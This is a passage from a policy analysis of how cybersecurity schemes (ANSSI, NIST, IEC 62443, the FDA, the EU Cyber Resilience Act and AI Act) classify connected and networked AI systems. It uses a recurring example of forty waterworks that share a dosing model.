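Agencies consider exposure at the next step, when they select security measures. NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* gives each impact level a standard set of measures, which agencies then adapt to their missions, surroundings and credible threats. An isolated waterworks and a connected one would therefore start from the same list, but the isolated one's operator could justify leaving some items out. NIST's *Guide for Mapping Types of Information and Systems to Security Categories* (2024), a working draft, keeps impact as the basis for categorization. CNSS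 (2022), the US committee responsible for national security systems, also adopts FIPS 199 for those systems.

The US Defense Department applies this approach to AI. Its tailoring guide, DoD (2025), bases an AI system's category on its mission, the impact of failure and the information it handles. The department considers connections later, when an official decides whether the system may operate. The system's team draws a boundary around it, assesses the data streams that cross the boundary, and signs a security agreement for every outside system it exchanges data with. One purpose of these agreements is to keep the department's defenders from mistaking the AI's activity for an attack.

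If the waterworks were on a military base, connecting it to the base network would not change its category. The connection would require an agreement and perhaps a new authorisation, which the guide says a system should need if its "risk posture" changes. Adding a new model to an approved system usually doesn't require a new authorisation, but the team still has to check the model for unacceptable risks.

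IEC 62443 bases its levels on the type of attacker and does not directly rate impact or connectivity. According to Schneider Electric's *IEC 62443 Standard*, level 1 covers people who cause harm by mistake, level 2 a lone individual with simple means, level 3 a group with specialist skills, and level 4 a state running a sophisticated campaign.

Connectivity can still influence which level an operator chooses. According to the IEC, which co-develops the standard, the operator divides a plant into zones and sets a target level for each zone and each connection between zones, based on threat and risk. Each target level is a list of seven numbers, one for each type of requirement. The waterworks could aim for level 3 on integrity and level 1 on confidentiality, with a separate number for restricting data flows.

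PERA's *What are Cyber Security Levels (SLs)* objects that levels based on attackers make it hard to compare a cyber risk with the other risks a company could spend money on reducing, and says many companies use levels based on consequences instead. Isolation also complicates attacker levels. An air gap keeps out nearly all opportunists but a smaller share of spies and dishonest employees, so the remaining attackers are more capable on average.

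### The case for counting connectivity

Security budgets are limited, and the same money can prevent far more harm at a plant connected to the internet than at an isolated one. Suppose attackers have a 10% chance per year of compromising a connected plant and a 0.1% chance of compromising an isolated one, and that a set of security measures halves both. The measures then prevent one compromise a year for every 20 connected plants, but only one for every 2,000 isolated plants. These percentages are invented, but it is hard to dispute that connected plants are at greater risk. The fake Ollama servers, for example, got almost all their requests from strangers who couldn't have reached a closed internal network directly. ISASecure, a certification body for industrial products, also lists growing interconnection among the trends that have made control systems more vulnerable.

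Dropping exposure from the class also removes an incentive to isolate systems. Under the 2014 method, the impact-4 waterworks could stay in class 2 by keeping its links to a minimum. Now it is in class 3 even with an air gap, so an operator may decide it might as well connect.

Besides network links, a plant's class affects staff training, backups and the security demands in supplier contracts. An isolated plant still needs most of these other measures, because isolation does little against a dishonest employee or a model with a backdoor planted before delivery. A lower class would reduce protection against such attacks, so the disagreement is substantive. ANSSI's approach seems better for plants that could kill people, but the savings from a lower class may matter more for a system that could only cause inconvenience.

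Much of the remaining dispute is about when to count exposure. An unconnected device does need fewer controls, as supporters of counting connectivity argue, but that doesn't require a lower class. An isolated plant has no remote maintenance to secure, and under NIST's approach its operator can drop other measures that serve no purpose there.

Both sides also agree that a new link should trigger a review of the class. ANSSI requires operators to review the class after any functional or technical change, except changes that only improve security. But because the review covers only impact, it will often confirm the old class, and the operator may conclude that the link is harmless. The risk analysis therefore has to cover any risks from the link that the review leaves out.

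That matters because a class is more visible than a risk analysis. A regulator can ask which class a plant is in and what follows from it. The risk analysis is longer, and the people who write it may work for the manager who wants the link. ANSSI's link rules partly solve this problem, since a class 3 plant should have a one-way gateway however unlikely its operator thinks an attack is. The rules for classes 1 and 2 are milder, so more depends on the operator's judgement.

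The title of Route Fifty's *When systems are connected, can any be called low impact?* (2009) raises a related objection to NIST's approach. An attacker can use a harmless system to reach an important one, as intruders did when they logged in to a separate database server with a stolen gateway password. An assessor who considers only the harmless system's own data will rate that system too low. An impact-only scheme can correct this by counting harm to other systems an attacker could reach through the one being rated. In NIST's power plant example, managers raise the confidentiality rating from low to moderate because a breach could also reveal information about the system itself. ANSSI has separate rules for links between zones of different classes.

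### Rating the capacity to connect

A compromise would be to count the connections a system is capable of making, before considering any safeguards. If the waterworks' controller had a built-in radio, the assessor would rate it as wireless even if the operator encrypted the signal or switched the radio off. Adding a firewall or better passwords would then not change the rating, which avoids the feedback loop. The rating would also be fairly stable, because hardware changes much more slowly than threats. Assessors set ANSSI's impact rating on the same principle, before counting measures that would limit the consequences.

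Assessors already did something similar under the 2014 method when they held likelihood constant. That workaround held everything constant, including the threat and the network links. Rating capacity would hold only the effect of safeguards constant, so a plant that added a modem would still get a new rating.

The main drawback of counting connectivity is that nearly every modern controller has a network port. If a port were enough, almost every system would get a high rating, and the scale would be as crowded as the old class 3. The assessor could instead count only connections that the system's design provides for, but then the rating would stay the same even if someone later plugged a cable into an unused port.

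A safeguard can also be hard to tell from a change in capacity. Switching off a controller's radio in software is a safeguard, because anyone with the right password can reverse it, while removing the radio changes what the controller can do. A data diode is somewhere in between, because it is a security product that physically blocks traffic in one direction. I would count it as a change in capacity because no password can reverse it, although an operator could still bypass it with a second cable.

 

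Publishing two values would avoid some of these problems. The waterworks could be "class 3, wireless", with the number set by impact and the word by capacity. The class would stay stable, and a regulator could still see at a glance that the plant had added a new kind of link. IEC 62443 already allows ratings that aren't a single number.

### When a link changes the harm

A class based on impact alone still depends on connectivity if network links affect impact. They don't at a waterworks with one pump, where the worst possible dose is the same whether an attacker gets in over the internet or with a USB stick.

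When one attack can hit many plants, safety engineers can't rely on their common assumption that two distant sites won't fail at the same moment. ANSSI rejects this assumption for networked systems with identical interfaces and generally treats an attack on one as an attack on all. Its worked example is a fictional wastewater company with several treatment plants that serve about 100,000 people. Functions such as pumping and oxygenation are in class 2 when each plant is assessed separately, but move to class 3 when the plants are assessed together, because they could then cause significant pollution beyond the sites.

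The same reasoning applies to the forty waterworks that train a shared dosing model. If each serves 30,000 people, losing one plant is level 1 on ANSSI's scale of economic disruption, where level 1 starts at 10,000 people. Losing all forty affects 1.2 million people, which is level 3. The effect on human harm is more important, because if a bad dose could kill one person in each town, a harmful shared model could kill several people at once, which is level 4. The waterworks that stayed in class 3 through every kind of link would therefore move to class 4 if it joined the training network. Since class 4 systems shouldn't receive data from an office network, the server that sends out the shared model could no longer be an ordinary office machine.

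Even isolated plants could fail together, for example if forty of them installed the same doctored file from the same supplier. An assessor therefore has to ask what the plants have in common, including their software and suppliers, as well as how they are connected.

For AI agents, impact and connectivity are even harder to separate. The dosing model can do harm only through its pump, but the head office's email agent can do harm through every file store, account and tool it can reach. Giving it access to the plant's maintenance account would both add a link and raise the worst-case impact, so even a class based only on impact would have to count that link. The Defense Department's guide allows for such changes by recommending that teams regularly check whether an AI system's outputs call for new data types or a different impact level. It suggests doing so at least every time the system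 needs reauthorisation, but an agent can gain a new tool in an afternoon, so its impact could change between checks.

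## When does a connection bring an AI product under cybersecurity law?

Most product laws apply before a sale, when nobody yet knows how a customer will connect the product. They therefore have to rely on what the manufacturer can know in advance, such as whether the product can connect, how people are likely to use it, or what happens if it fails.

### From tiers to "cyber devices"

In October 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed dividing medical devices into two cybersecurity tiers. According to *FDA Responds to Device Software Vulnerabilities by Releasing New Draft Cybersecurity Guidance*, a summary by the law firm Mintz, a device would be in Tier 1, "higher cybersecurity risk", if it could connect to another product, a network or the internet and if an attack on it could directly harm more than one patient. All other devices would be in Tier 2. Tier 1 examples included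 insulin pumps, dialysis devices and pacemakers. A pacemaker has only one patient, but presumably qualified because an attack could hit many pacemakers of the same model.

The proposal combined exposure and impact, as ANSSI's 2014 method did, but reduced each to a yes-or-no question. A connected thermometer that couldn't hurt anyone would have been in Tier 2, and so would a dangerous pump with no way to connect. Mintz pointed out that the draft left open whether software sold on its own could be in Tier 1. An attacker might, for example, cause a program that marks suspicious areas on scans to miss some of them.

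The FDA never put the tiers into effect. Its 2014 guidance stayed in place until final guidance replaced it in 2023, according to RAPS's *FDA replaces cybersecurity guidance for medical devices, again*. The current version, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), has no tiers. The FDA expects manufacturers to match their security work and paperwork to the risk they find in each device.

Meanwhile, Congress had turned half of the Tier 1 test into law. Section 524B of the US law on drugs and medical devices, in effect since March 2023, defines a "cyber device" as one that includes software, can connect to the internet, and has technological characteristics that could be vulnerable to cyber threats. The definition doesn't include harm to patients as a criterion, so a thermometer that can connect can count as a cyber device, just as a surgical robot can. It also covers software that is itself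 a device, which settles the question Mintz raised.

### What counts as an "ability" to connect

The FDA reads "ability" very broadly. A device has it if anyone could connect it to the internet by any means, whether or not the manufacturer intended this. Wi-Fi, Bluetooth, mobile data, and Ethernet, serial and USB ports all count, as does the magnetic link between a doctor's programming unit and an implant. A USB port counts even if only service engineers use it, and only briefly. The FDA argues that if a device can connect, someone may connect it, and cites WannaCry, the ransomware that reached medical devices in hospitals. Hogan Lovells' *FDA finalizes cyber device "select updates" guidance* concludes that the FDA will probably treat almost any device with updatable software as a cyber device.

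A portable ultrasound scanner with a built-in AI model and a USB port would be a cyber device even if the hospital never connected it to a network. The manufacturer could change that by removing the port, but a promise from the hospital to keep the scanner offline wouldn't be enough. Counting the USB port makes sense as a precaution, because a USB stick can carry a doctored model file onto an offline machine, but it stretches the meaning of "internet". The FDA's guidance isn't binding, so a manufacturer could argue that Congress meant something narrower, but it probably has little to gain from arguing with the agency whose permission it needs to sell the device.

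A manufacturer that applies to sell a cyber device has three main duties:

- It must submit a plan for finding, disclosing and fixing vulnerabilities after the device goes on sale.
- It must keep up processes that give reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are secure. This includes releasing routine fixes on a regular cycle and urgent ones as soon as possible.
- It must provide a list of the device's software components, including commercial and open-source ones.

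"Related systems" include update servers and connections to hospital networks. If the scanner's manufacturer updates the AI model from a server, it also has to consider that server's security.

A product's ability to connect triggers these duties, but the harm it could cause influences how the manufacturer fulfils them. The FDA suggests that a connected thermometer may pose less risk than a connected surgical robot, and this difference can affect how often the manufacturer needs to release routine fixes. It adds that an attacker might use the thermometer to reach other devices.

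Section 524B also leaves out some low-risk devices. It applies only to manufacturers that submit certain types of application, and the FDA exempts some devices from these. An exempt device can therefore have Wi-Fi without triggering the section's duties. The FDA's recommendations still apply to it, but they are not binding.

The FDA's rules for changes to a device suit ordinary software better than AI. The FDA lists new connectivity features among the changes that may affect cybersecurity, and a manufacturer that needs approval for one has to submit the full documentation. It lists algorithm changes that leave the software's structure and connectivity alone among those unlikely to affect cybersecurity. Retraining a model on new data could fit that description, even though retraining is when poisoned data would get in. A manufacturer that read the guidance literally could then submit only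 a reference to its earlier plan, a report on any critical vulnerabilities and the component list. The FDA says it will consider known security concerns whatever the type of change, so it could still ask where the new data came from.

### Why the guidance also covers unconnected devices

The FDA's guidance applies to more devices than section 524B does. It covers any device with cybersecurity considerations, including those with no connection, because the FDA regards cybersecurity as part of a device's safety.

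Its example is a thermometer. A simple one with no connection might need only a few security controls. The manufacturer should do substantially more if the thermometer connects to a network or another device, or if it is part of a safety-critical control loop. In an incubator, a thermometer might automatically control the heater, and could then endanger a baby even if the incubator had no outside connection. In this example, either connection or potential harm is enough to call for stricter security, whereas the 2018 tiers required both.

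The FDA tells manufacturers of connected devices to assume that an attacker already controls the hospital's network and can alter, block or resend messages. It also considers the likelihood of an attack impossible to calculate from past incidents, so it asks how easily someone could exploit a weakness. A manufacturer that follows this advice can't excuse a missing login by saying that hospital networks are usually safe.

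The guidance recommends little that is specific to AI. It applies its general objectives, such as authenticity, confidentiality and timely updates, to devices that contain AI. It also recommends testing devices with malformed and unexpected inputs and looking for risks from suppliers. A manufacturer could use these tests and supplier checks to look for evasion attacks and poisoned data, but its device could also pass a test with malformed files without ever being tested on a normal-looking scan that someone has subtly altered. A separate FDA draft from January 2025, on AI-enabled devices, explicitly names data poisoning, evasion and model theft as threats to consider.

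### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) covers hardware and software that companies make available on the EU market. A product is in scope if its intended or reasonably foreseeable use includes a direct or indirect data connection to a device or network. A product connects indirectly when it does so as part of a larger system, as an image recognition module does inside a networked camera. The law firm Lewis Silkin notes that the Act can also cover standalone software such as apps.

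A connection to another device is enough, so an air gap takes very few products out of the Act's scope. The waterworks' controller exchanges data with its sensors and the technician's laptop, and its manufacturer could easily foresee both connections. The Act would therefore cover the controller even in a locked building with no network. It would probably not cover a sealed alarm that runs a small model and only flashes a light.

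The manufacturer, not the waterworks, has most of the duties. If the waterworks trained a dosing model purely for its own use, it would probably have no duties under the Act for that model, because it wouldn't be supplying it to anyone.

The Act leaves out medical devices. Taylor Wessing (2025) notes that the separate EU rules for these devices already include cybersecurity requirements. Some network equipment faces stricter checks than other products.

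Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. According to the independent guide cyberresilienceact.eu, they have 24 hours to give an early warning, 72 hours to submit a fuller notification, and 14 days after a fix to submit a final report. Manufacturers' remaining duties start on 11 December 2027. As of July 2026, the EU had not officially listed any of the technical standards that would let a manufacturer presume its product complies.

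The EU's AI Act sets separate cybersecurity requirements for high-risk AI systems. Under *Article 12 High-risk AI systems* (2024), a provision of the Cyber Resilience Act, a system that falls under both Acts counts as meeting those requirements if it satisfies three conditions. The product must have the security properties that the Cyber Resilience Act requires, the manufacturer must handle vulnerabilities as that Act requires, and the manufacturer's formal declaration of conformity must cover the AI Act's requirements. In July 2026, the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added the same rule to the AI Act to make it easier to find.

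The shortcut covers cybersecurity but not accuracy or robustness, so a manufacturer must still show that its model handles faults and errors. The shortcut also shouldn't let a manufacturer ignore AI-specific attacks, since the preamble to the Cyber Resilience Act mentions data poisoning and adversarial attacks as things to consider in the risk assessment. It is hard to predict how thoroughly manufacturers will consider these attacks while there are no official standards to follow.

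Oddly, only a product with a data connection can use the shortcut. The manufacturer of a sealed high-risk device has fewer cybersecurity laws to comply with, but must show separately that the device meets the AI Act's requirements.

### Radio equipment

Until the Cyber Resilience Act fully applies, the EU has narrower rules for wireless products. Since 1 August 2025, certain types of radio equipment have had to protect networks from harm, protect personal data and guard against fraud. The rules mainly cover equipment that can communicate over the internet, either directly or through another device, as a baby monitor might through a phone. The privacy rules also cover some toys, childcare products and wearables that can't connect to the internet. An AI camera that connects only by cable is outside these rules, although an attacker on the internet may be able to reach it just as easily.

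*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/339* (2026) ends these rules on 11 December 2027, the day the Cyber Resilience Act fully applies. The European Commission reasons that the Act includes all the old requirements, so keeping both would regulate the same equipment twice. Authorities can still act against equipment that went on sale under the old rules and didn't comply with them.

A radio product can also contain an AI system that is high-risk under the AI Act. For regulated products, an AI system is generally high-risk only if it is a safety component or the product itself, and the product needs an assessment by an outside body. Digital Watch's *AI cybersecurity in devices deemed high-risk by European Commission* describes an early Commission paper on internet-connected devices that treated AI components for cybersecurity and emergency services as high-risk, even if the manufacturer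 could avoid an outside assessment by following official standards.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) kept that view of self-assessment but focused more on what happens when the AI fails. A connection makes no difference in the following examples. An AI system that recommends music in a connected toy is not a safety component. An AI system that learns a household's routine in a smart thermostat is not one either, as long as its failure would cause only discomfort or higher bills. But an AI system that makes a gas heater more efficient is a safety component if its failure could produce carbon monoxide. A cybersecurity component can also qualify if its failure could endanger people or property.

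The Digital Omnibus, which came after the draft guidelines, appears to narrow the high-risk category. An outside assessment no longer counts if it is required only for reasons unrelated to health and safety. The draft guidelines note that manufacturers of radio equipment can assess safety themselves without having to use official standards. If a payment terminal needs an outside assessment only because of fraud risks, an AI fraud detector inside it no longer seems to be high-risk by this route, though a component that places emergency calls still might be. The fraud rules for radio equipment will in any case have ended by August 2028, when the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems in regulated products begin.

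### Article 15 of the AI Act

Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure, whether or not they are connected to a network. They must resist attempts by outsiders to change their behaviour or performance by exploiting weaknesses. The article lists several AI-specific attacks that providers must address where appropriate, including poisoned training data, tampered pre-trained components, inputs designed to fool the model, and attacks on confidentiality.

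This scope is right for attacks that don't need a network connection, such as a backdoor planted before delivery. Connectivity can still matter under the words "where appropriate". The provider of an isolated system could reasonably spend less on blocking attacks that need thousands of queries, but isolation would not justify ignoring where the training data came from.

Whether a system is high-risk depends instead on its use. The waterworks' dosing model would probably count as high-risk, as a safety component in the water supply. Under the Digital Omnibus, AI used solely for purposes such as efficiency or convenience is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A model that only schedules the pumps for hours when electricity is cheap might therefore be exempt. The draft guidelines also note that, in critical infrastructure, a component used solely for cybersecurity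 is not a safety component. An AI program that only monitors the waterworks' network for intruders would therefore not be high-risk, although it is probably more exposed than the dosing model.

Under the Digital Omnibus, Article 15 will no longer apply directly to AI safety components in machinery such as industrial robots. Instead, the Commission must write matching requirements into the EU's machinery rules by August 2028.

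The Digital Omnibus also postponed the start of Article 15, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. The dates now stand as follows.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Section 524B (US) | In effect since 29 March 2023 |
| EU cybersecurity rules for radio equipment | In effect since 1 August 2025; end on 11 December 2027 |
| Cyber Resilience Act: reporting | In effect since 11 September 2026 |
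| Cyber Resilience Act: remaining duties for manufacturers | Start on 11 December 2027 |
| Article 15: uses listed in the AI Act, such as water supply | Starts on 2 December 2027 |
| Article 15: AI in regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices | Starts on 2 August 2028 |

Systems already on the market by the relevant date don't have to comply until their design changes significantly. Those meant for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030 even without a change. A dosing model sold today to a private water company could therefore stay outside Article 15 for years. Redesigning it to allow remote control might well count as a significant change, which would bring it under Article 15 even though the article doesn't mention connections.

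### Comparing the triggers

A law could apply to products that are actually connected, products that can connect, or products with a sensitive use. Section 524B depends on the ability to connect. The Cyber Resilience Act depends on foreseeable connections, a test that in practice covers nearly every product able to connect. The AI Act depends on use and on the consequences of failure. None of the product laws above requires an actual connection. The US Defense Department does require a security agreement for each outside connection, but its rule applies to systems in operation.

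The table applies each trigger on its own to four AI products, ignoring exemptions for particular sectors.

| Product | Actual link | Ability to connect | Sensitive use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ultrasound scanner that stays offline but has a USB port | Missed | Caught | Caught, if it needs an outside assessment |
| Smart thermostat that learns a household's routine | Caught | Caught | Missed |
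| Sealed gas detector with no ports or radio | Missed | Missed | Caught, if it needs an outside assessment |
| Office agent that reads and sends email | Caught | Caught | Missed |

An actual connection is the most accurate sign that a product is currently exposed, but it is a poor test for when a manufacturer's duties should begin. Under that test, the scanner would become subject to the law only when someone plugged in a cable, and by then its manufacturer could no longer redesign it.

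Using the ability to connect as the test avoids that problem. The test covers too many products to be much use for ranking them, but it works for section 524B because fixing vulnerabilities and listing software components are sensible duties for almost any device with software. Under the 2018 tiers, the FDA would have held devices that could harm several patients to a higher standard, and it can still do so through its risk-based guidance.

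A trigger based on use is the only one of the three that covers the gas detector. It also fits AI-specific attacks best, since many of them start with the training data or the supplier. But it doesn't cover the email agent, which is highly exposed, because ordinary office work isn't a high-risk use and Article 15 therefore doesn't apply. If a company sells the agent as software to install, the Cyber Resilience Act should cover it. The Act should also cover any remote processing the product depends on, which CMS's *Does the EU Cyber Resilience Act apply to your product* includes in the definition of a product. If customers use the agent only through a website, it may well fall outside that Act too, because it is a service rather than a product. The AI Act separately requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to secure them, but that duty doesn't extend to the agents other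 companies build on them.

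## Is a system that is itself a network rated higher than one that is only connected?

Often it is, although none of the main schemes (ANSSI, NIST, IEC 62443, CVSS, AIVSS, the FDA, the Cyber Resilience Act and the AI Act) has a separate class for networked AI. A networked system can still get a higher rating under several of them because more depends on it. For example, an AI system that runs a mobile network can cut off all its customers, and a dosing model shared by forty waterworks can harm people in forty towns.

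### AI that runs a communications network

Under the Cyber Resilience Act, most products are in a default tier, and their manufacturers can assess them without outside help. CMS gives a connected coffee machine as an example. But the Act also lists "important" products that face stricter assessment. According to Prighter's *Annex III Important Products with Digital Elements*, these include network management systems, routers, switches and modems for connecting to the internet. All of these are in class I, the milder of two classes. An AI program that steers phones between mobile masts would probably count as a network management system.

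A manufacturer can do its own assessment of a class I product only if it fully follows a recognised standard or an accepted equivalent. Otherwise, an outside body has to assess the product. ETSI's *EN 304 627* (2026), the planned standard for routers, modems and switches, was still a draft in July.

The Act reserves the list for products that protect other products or could disrupt many of them, and it gives network management as an example. The stricter tier is therefore based more on impact than on exposure. An attacker may be able to reach a coffee machine as easily as a router, but an attack on the router can affect all the devices whose traffic it carries.

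*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2392* (2025) bases a product's tier on its core function, so a router stays on the list if its manufacturer adds an AI assistant. According to the preamble, reproduced on the legal site Europalov, software that coordinates responses to security incidents isn't a listed product merely because it can also gather and analyse security data, as one listed type does. By the same logic, an office AI agent with permission to reconfigure the company's routers would stay in the default tier. The rule is easy to apply before a sale, but an attacker who hijacks that agent may gain as much control over the network as one who hijacks a listed product.

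The EU's NIS2 Directive (2022) regulates operators instead of products, and it is stricter with telecoms companies than with most others. It covers providers of public communications networks of any size, but usually excludes water suppliers with fewer than 50 staff and a turnover of at most €10 million. A medium-sized telecoms provider also counts as "essential", so regulators can inspect it without waiting for signs of a problem, whereas a medium-sized water supplier normally counts only as "important". These rules don't depend on whether the company uses AI, and a water company doesn't become a telecoms provider by running a private network between its own sites.

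The AI Act classes AI in critical digital infrastructure as high-risk only if it is a safety component. The European Commission gives the example of an AI system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre, which is high-risk because it directly protects people and equipment. The Commission says AI that predicts a network's load or optimises the network has no direct safety function. The phone-steering program would therefore probably not be high-risk, though that seems debatable for a network that carries emergency calls.

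The Commission applies the exemption for AI used solely for cybersecurity to a program that monitors an electricity grid's communications for intruders but runs independently of the systems that control the power. The Cyber Resilience Act is stricter with such a program than with a router, because it puts intrusion detection systems in class II, where an outside body must always take part in the assessment.

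| AI product | Cyber Resilience Act | AI Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Program that steers phones between masts | Probably important, class I | Probably not high-risk |
| Intrusion detector for an electricity grid | Probably important, class II | Not high-risk |
| Fire alarm controller for a cloud computing centre | Probably default | High-risk |
| Pressure sensor for a drinking water network | Probably default | High-risk |

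The two laws rank these products in nearly opposite orders, mainly because the first law's list reflects harm to other products and networks, while the second's reflects harm to people. A company therefore has to check both to know how strictly the law treats its networked AI.

US federal agencies have a general rule for rating a network. NIST's *SP 800-60* (2021) explains that a network has no information of its own, so in each category it takes the highest rating of any system it supports. If the waterworks' company followed this rule, the result might look like this:

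| System | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dosing controller | Low | High | High |
| Email agent | Moderate | Moderate | Low |
| Network that carries both | Moderate | High | High |

The network is rated at least as high as each system on every count, and higher than each system on at least one. But taking the highest rating ignores how many systems there are, so a network that carries a thousand low-impact systems would still be low-impact. NIST lets agencies correct this by raising a system's rating when many other systems rely on it. NIST's 2024 working draft still lists large interconnecting systems as a factor to consider.

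### Dividing a network into zones

A network of cooperating nodes has no obvious edge, so the assessor first has to decide what counts as the system. ANSSI tells operators to start with a whole site or infrastructure, including every location involved in the process, and find the highest class it needs. They then divide it into zones, or groups of equipment with the same security requirements, and classify each zone. Operators may divide the equipment by function, location, manufacturer or administrator.

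The second step can save a lot of money, because without it an operator might have to apply class 3 measures to equipment that only needs class 2. At a high-hazard chemical site, for example, ANSSI expects the site as a whole to be class 3 or even 4, but thinks some production systems may need only class 2.

IEC 62443 calls the links between zones conduits. As ANSSI summarises the standard, a device takes the highest security level of any device it connects to within its zone, and a conduit takes the highest level of the zones it joins. Suppose the dosing controller needs level 3 and the 200 computers at head office need only level 1. If they all share one zone and can connect to the controller, all 200 computers have to meet level 3. If the company segments the network so that the controller has its own zone, only the controller and the conduit have to meet level 3.

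ANSSI has a similar rule for zones that an operator can't separate well enough. For example, if a safety system can't be separated from the ordinary controllers, both should get the higher class.

### Combining the classes

ANSSI's wastewater example describes a fictional company that supervises its plants from one monitoring centre. ANSSI first classifies each function as if there were only one plant, then considers all the plants together, and finally accounts for dependencies between functions. This last step raises some classes further than the joint assessment alone does.

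| Function | One plant | All plants together | With dependencies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pumping, pretreatment, oxygenation and clarification | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Sludge recovery | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Monitoring | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Video surveillance | 2 | 2 | 2 |

None of the seven functions starts in class 3, but six end up there. Monitoring rises the most. It starts in class 1 because the plants would keep running if the monitoring centre failed on its own. But the centre exchanges data with the other functions in both directions, so an attacker who controlled it could try to reach them all.

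Video surveillance stays in class 2 because an attack on every camera at once would do no direct harm unless intruders also turned up at every site. ANSSI suggests the company could begin by moving the cameras to a physically separate network.

ANSSI's general rule on dependencies is less strict than this example. If one zone needs data from another zone of the same class, ANSSI considers the link's risk acceptable. If the classes differ, the operator has to secure the link, but the rule doesn't require raising the lower class. ANSSI doesn't explain why the example raises the classes instead, but the reason may be the two-way traffic with the monitoring centre.

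The server that trains the forty waterworks' shared model is in much the same position as the monitoring centre. All forty controllers load whatever model it sends them, so it should have the same class as the controllers unless each plant can reliably check a new model before using it. An assessor who rated the server alone might well put it in class 1, because it doesn't add chlorine itself and the plants could keep using the old model if it broke down.

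The controllers' own class depends on the order of the calculation, as the case of one possible death per town shows:

| Method | Calculation | Class |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Classify each plant separately | One death | 3 for each plant |
| Take the highest of the forty classes | The highest of forty 3s | 3 |
| Add up the harm, then classify | Forty deaths | 4 for each plant |

ANSSI uses the second method to combine ordinary zones and the third for sites that an attacker can hit at the same time. It recommends classifying each of those sites by the combined harm at all of them. ANSSI acknowledges that this greatly raises the class of small systems spread across the country.

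The higher class is justified if a compromise of a small plant could spread to the others through the shared model, even though the plant's manager may find it unfair because the plant itself hasn't changed. If the plant receives the model but never sends updates, the case for such strict protection is weaker, and the money would probably be better spent on protecting the server.

In ANSSI's example, one company runs every plant and can assess them together. If the forty waterworks have forty owners, each could rate its own plant carefully and still overlook the model they all share. ANSSI requires each responsible organisation to define what its assessment covers, but doesn't say who should assess a system that belongs to forty of them. The organisation that runs the training server is the obvious choice, because it already deals with all the plants. The owners could require a joint assessment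 before joining.

### Why a spare may not help

Engineers often install a second controller in case the first one fails. If each controller is down one day in 100, and the failures are independent, both are down only one day in 10,000. But an attacker who can compromise one controller can usually compromise an identical spare the same way. ANSSI therefore tells assessors to treat physically redundant systems as if attackers hit them at the same time. The spare still protects against a burnt-out power supply, but it doesn't lower the impact of an attack.

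ANSSI makes an exception for functional redundancy, where the backup does the job differently. At the waterworks, this could be an operator who measures the chlorine and sets the pump by hand.

Buying the spare from another manufacturer helps less than it seems to, because different brands may contain the same components and therefore the same flaws. With AI, different machines can also fail together because of their models. If two different controllers run the same dosing model, a reading that causes an error in one will cause the same error in the other. Even two different models can share a fault if they were trained on the same poisoned logs. Before counting a backup as independent, an assessor should therefore check where its model and training data came from, as well as who built the hardware.

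### The FDA's system-wide views

The FDA addresses connected systems by asking for documentation instead of assigning them a class. It recommends that manufacturers applying to sell a device submit four types of "view", with diagrams and explanations. The global system view shows the device and everything it connects to, including update servers, the hospital's network, cloud services and the patient's home network. The multi-patient harm view describes how the device and its surroundings would resist or respond to an attack that could harm many patients.

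The FDA's example is a set of bedside monitors that all restart at once. Suppose a ward has 30 monitors and five nurses, and each nurse can watch one patient continuously. If one monitor restarts, a nurse can watch that patient until it comes back. If all 30 restart, 25 patients have nobody watching them. An assessor who studied one monitor would find almost no harm, and multiplying that result by 30 would still give almost none, because the danger comes from having too few nurses when the monitors restart together.

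The waterworks could run out of help in the same way. If one plant had to shut down, its neighbours might send tankers of clean water, but they couldn't if a harmful shared model had shut down all forty. Adding up the harm at each plant would therefore understate the total, though it is better than taking the highest class.

The FDA says that multi-patient risks may need a different assessment from other risks. It also recommends that manufacturers submit test results showing that the defences in the views work. The forty waterworks aren't medical devices, but they could use the same four views:

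| View | For a medical device | For the forty waterworks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Global system | The device and all its connections | The controllers, the training server, the links between them and the suppliers' remote access |
| Multi-patient harm | Attacks that could harm many patients | A harmful shared model that reaches every plant in the same round |
| Updates | The whole path from the update server to the device, including equipment that the manufacturer doesn't control | The path of a new model from the server, over leased lines, to each controller |
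| Security use cases | Functions where a compromise could affect safety, in states such as standby | Changing the dose, losing the sensor readings and installing a new model |

A joint set of documents would show that forty towns depend on the same model, while forty separate sets would each show only one controller with a link to an outside server. The joint set would also help the owners decide where to act. For example, they could send each new model to two plants and wait a month before sending it to the rest. A harmful model might still reach the other plants if its fault appeared only after a storm, but one with an obvious fault would affect two towns instead of forty.

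The views are less useful for comparing systems because they don't produce a rating. However, the FDA expects them to include more use cases for a device with network or cloud access than for one with only a USB port.

### Teams of AI agents

NIST plans separate guidance for multi-agent AI systems but does not plan a separate class for them. The guidance is part of a project now called *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2026), in which each overlay adapts NIST's general catalogue of security measures to one type of system or use. NIST renamed the project in October, after an executive order required US agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes single agents and multi-agent systems separately because the agents in a multi-agent system also have to coordinate their actions.

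The multi-agent overlay was still a proposal in October 2026. The only outline NIST had released for discussion covers predictive AI, such as programs that screen job applications. NIST's *COSAiS Predictive AI annotated outline* (2026) assumes that an organisation already has the standard measures for a moderate-impact system in place, although NIST invites other suggestions. If the multi-agent overlay works the same way, the number of agents will affect which extra measures an organisation needs, but not the system's impact category.

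OWASP's AIVSS does give points for working with other agents, but only as one of its ten factors. For a flaw with a CVSS score of 6.9, a working demonstration and weak protection, raising that factor from 0 to 1 adds

(10 − 6.9) × (1 / 10) × 0.97 = 0.30 points

The increase is the same for a team of two agents as for a network of a million. It also doesn't depend on whether the other agents can do anything dangerous, so an assessor has to account for their capabilities separately.

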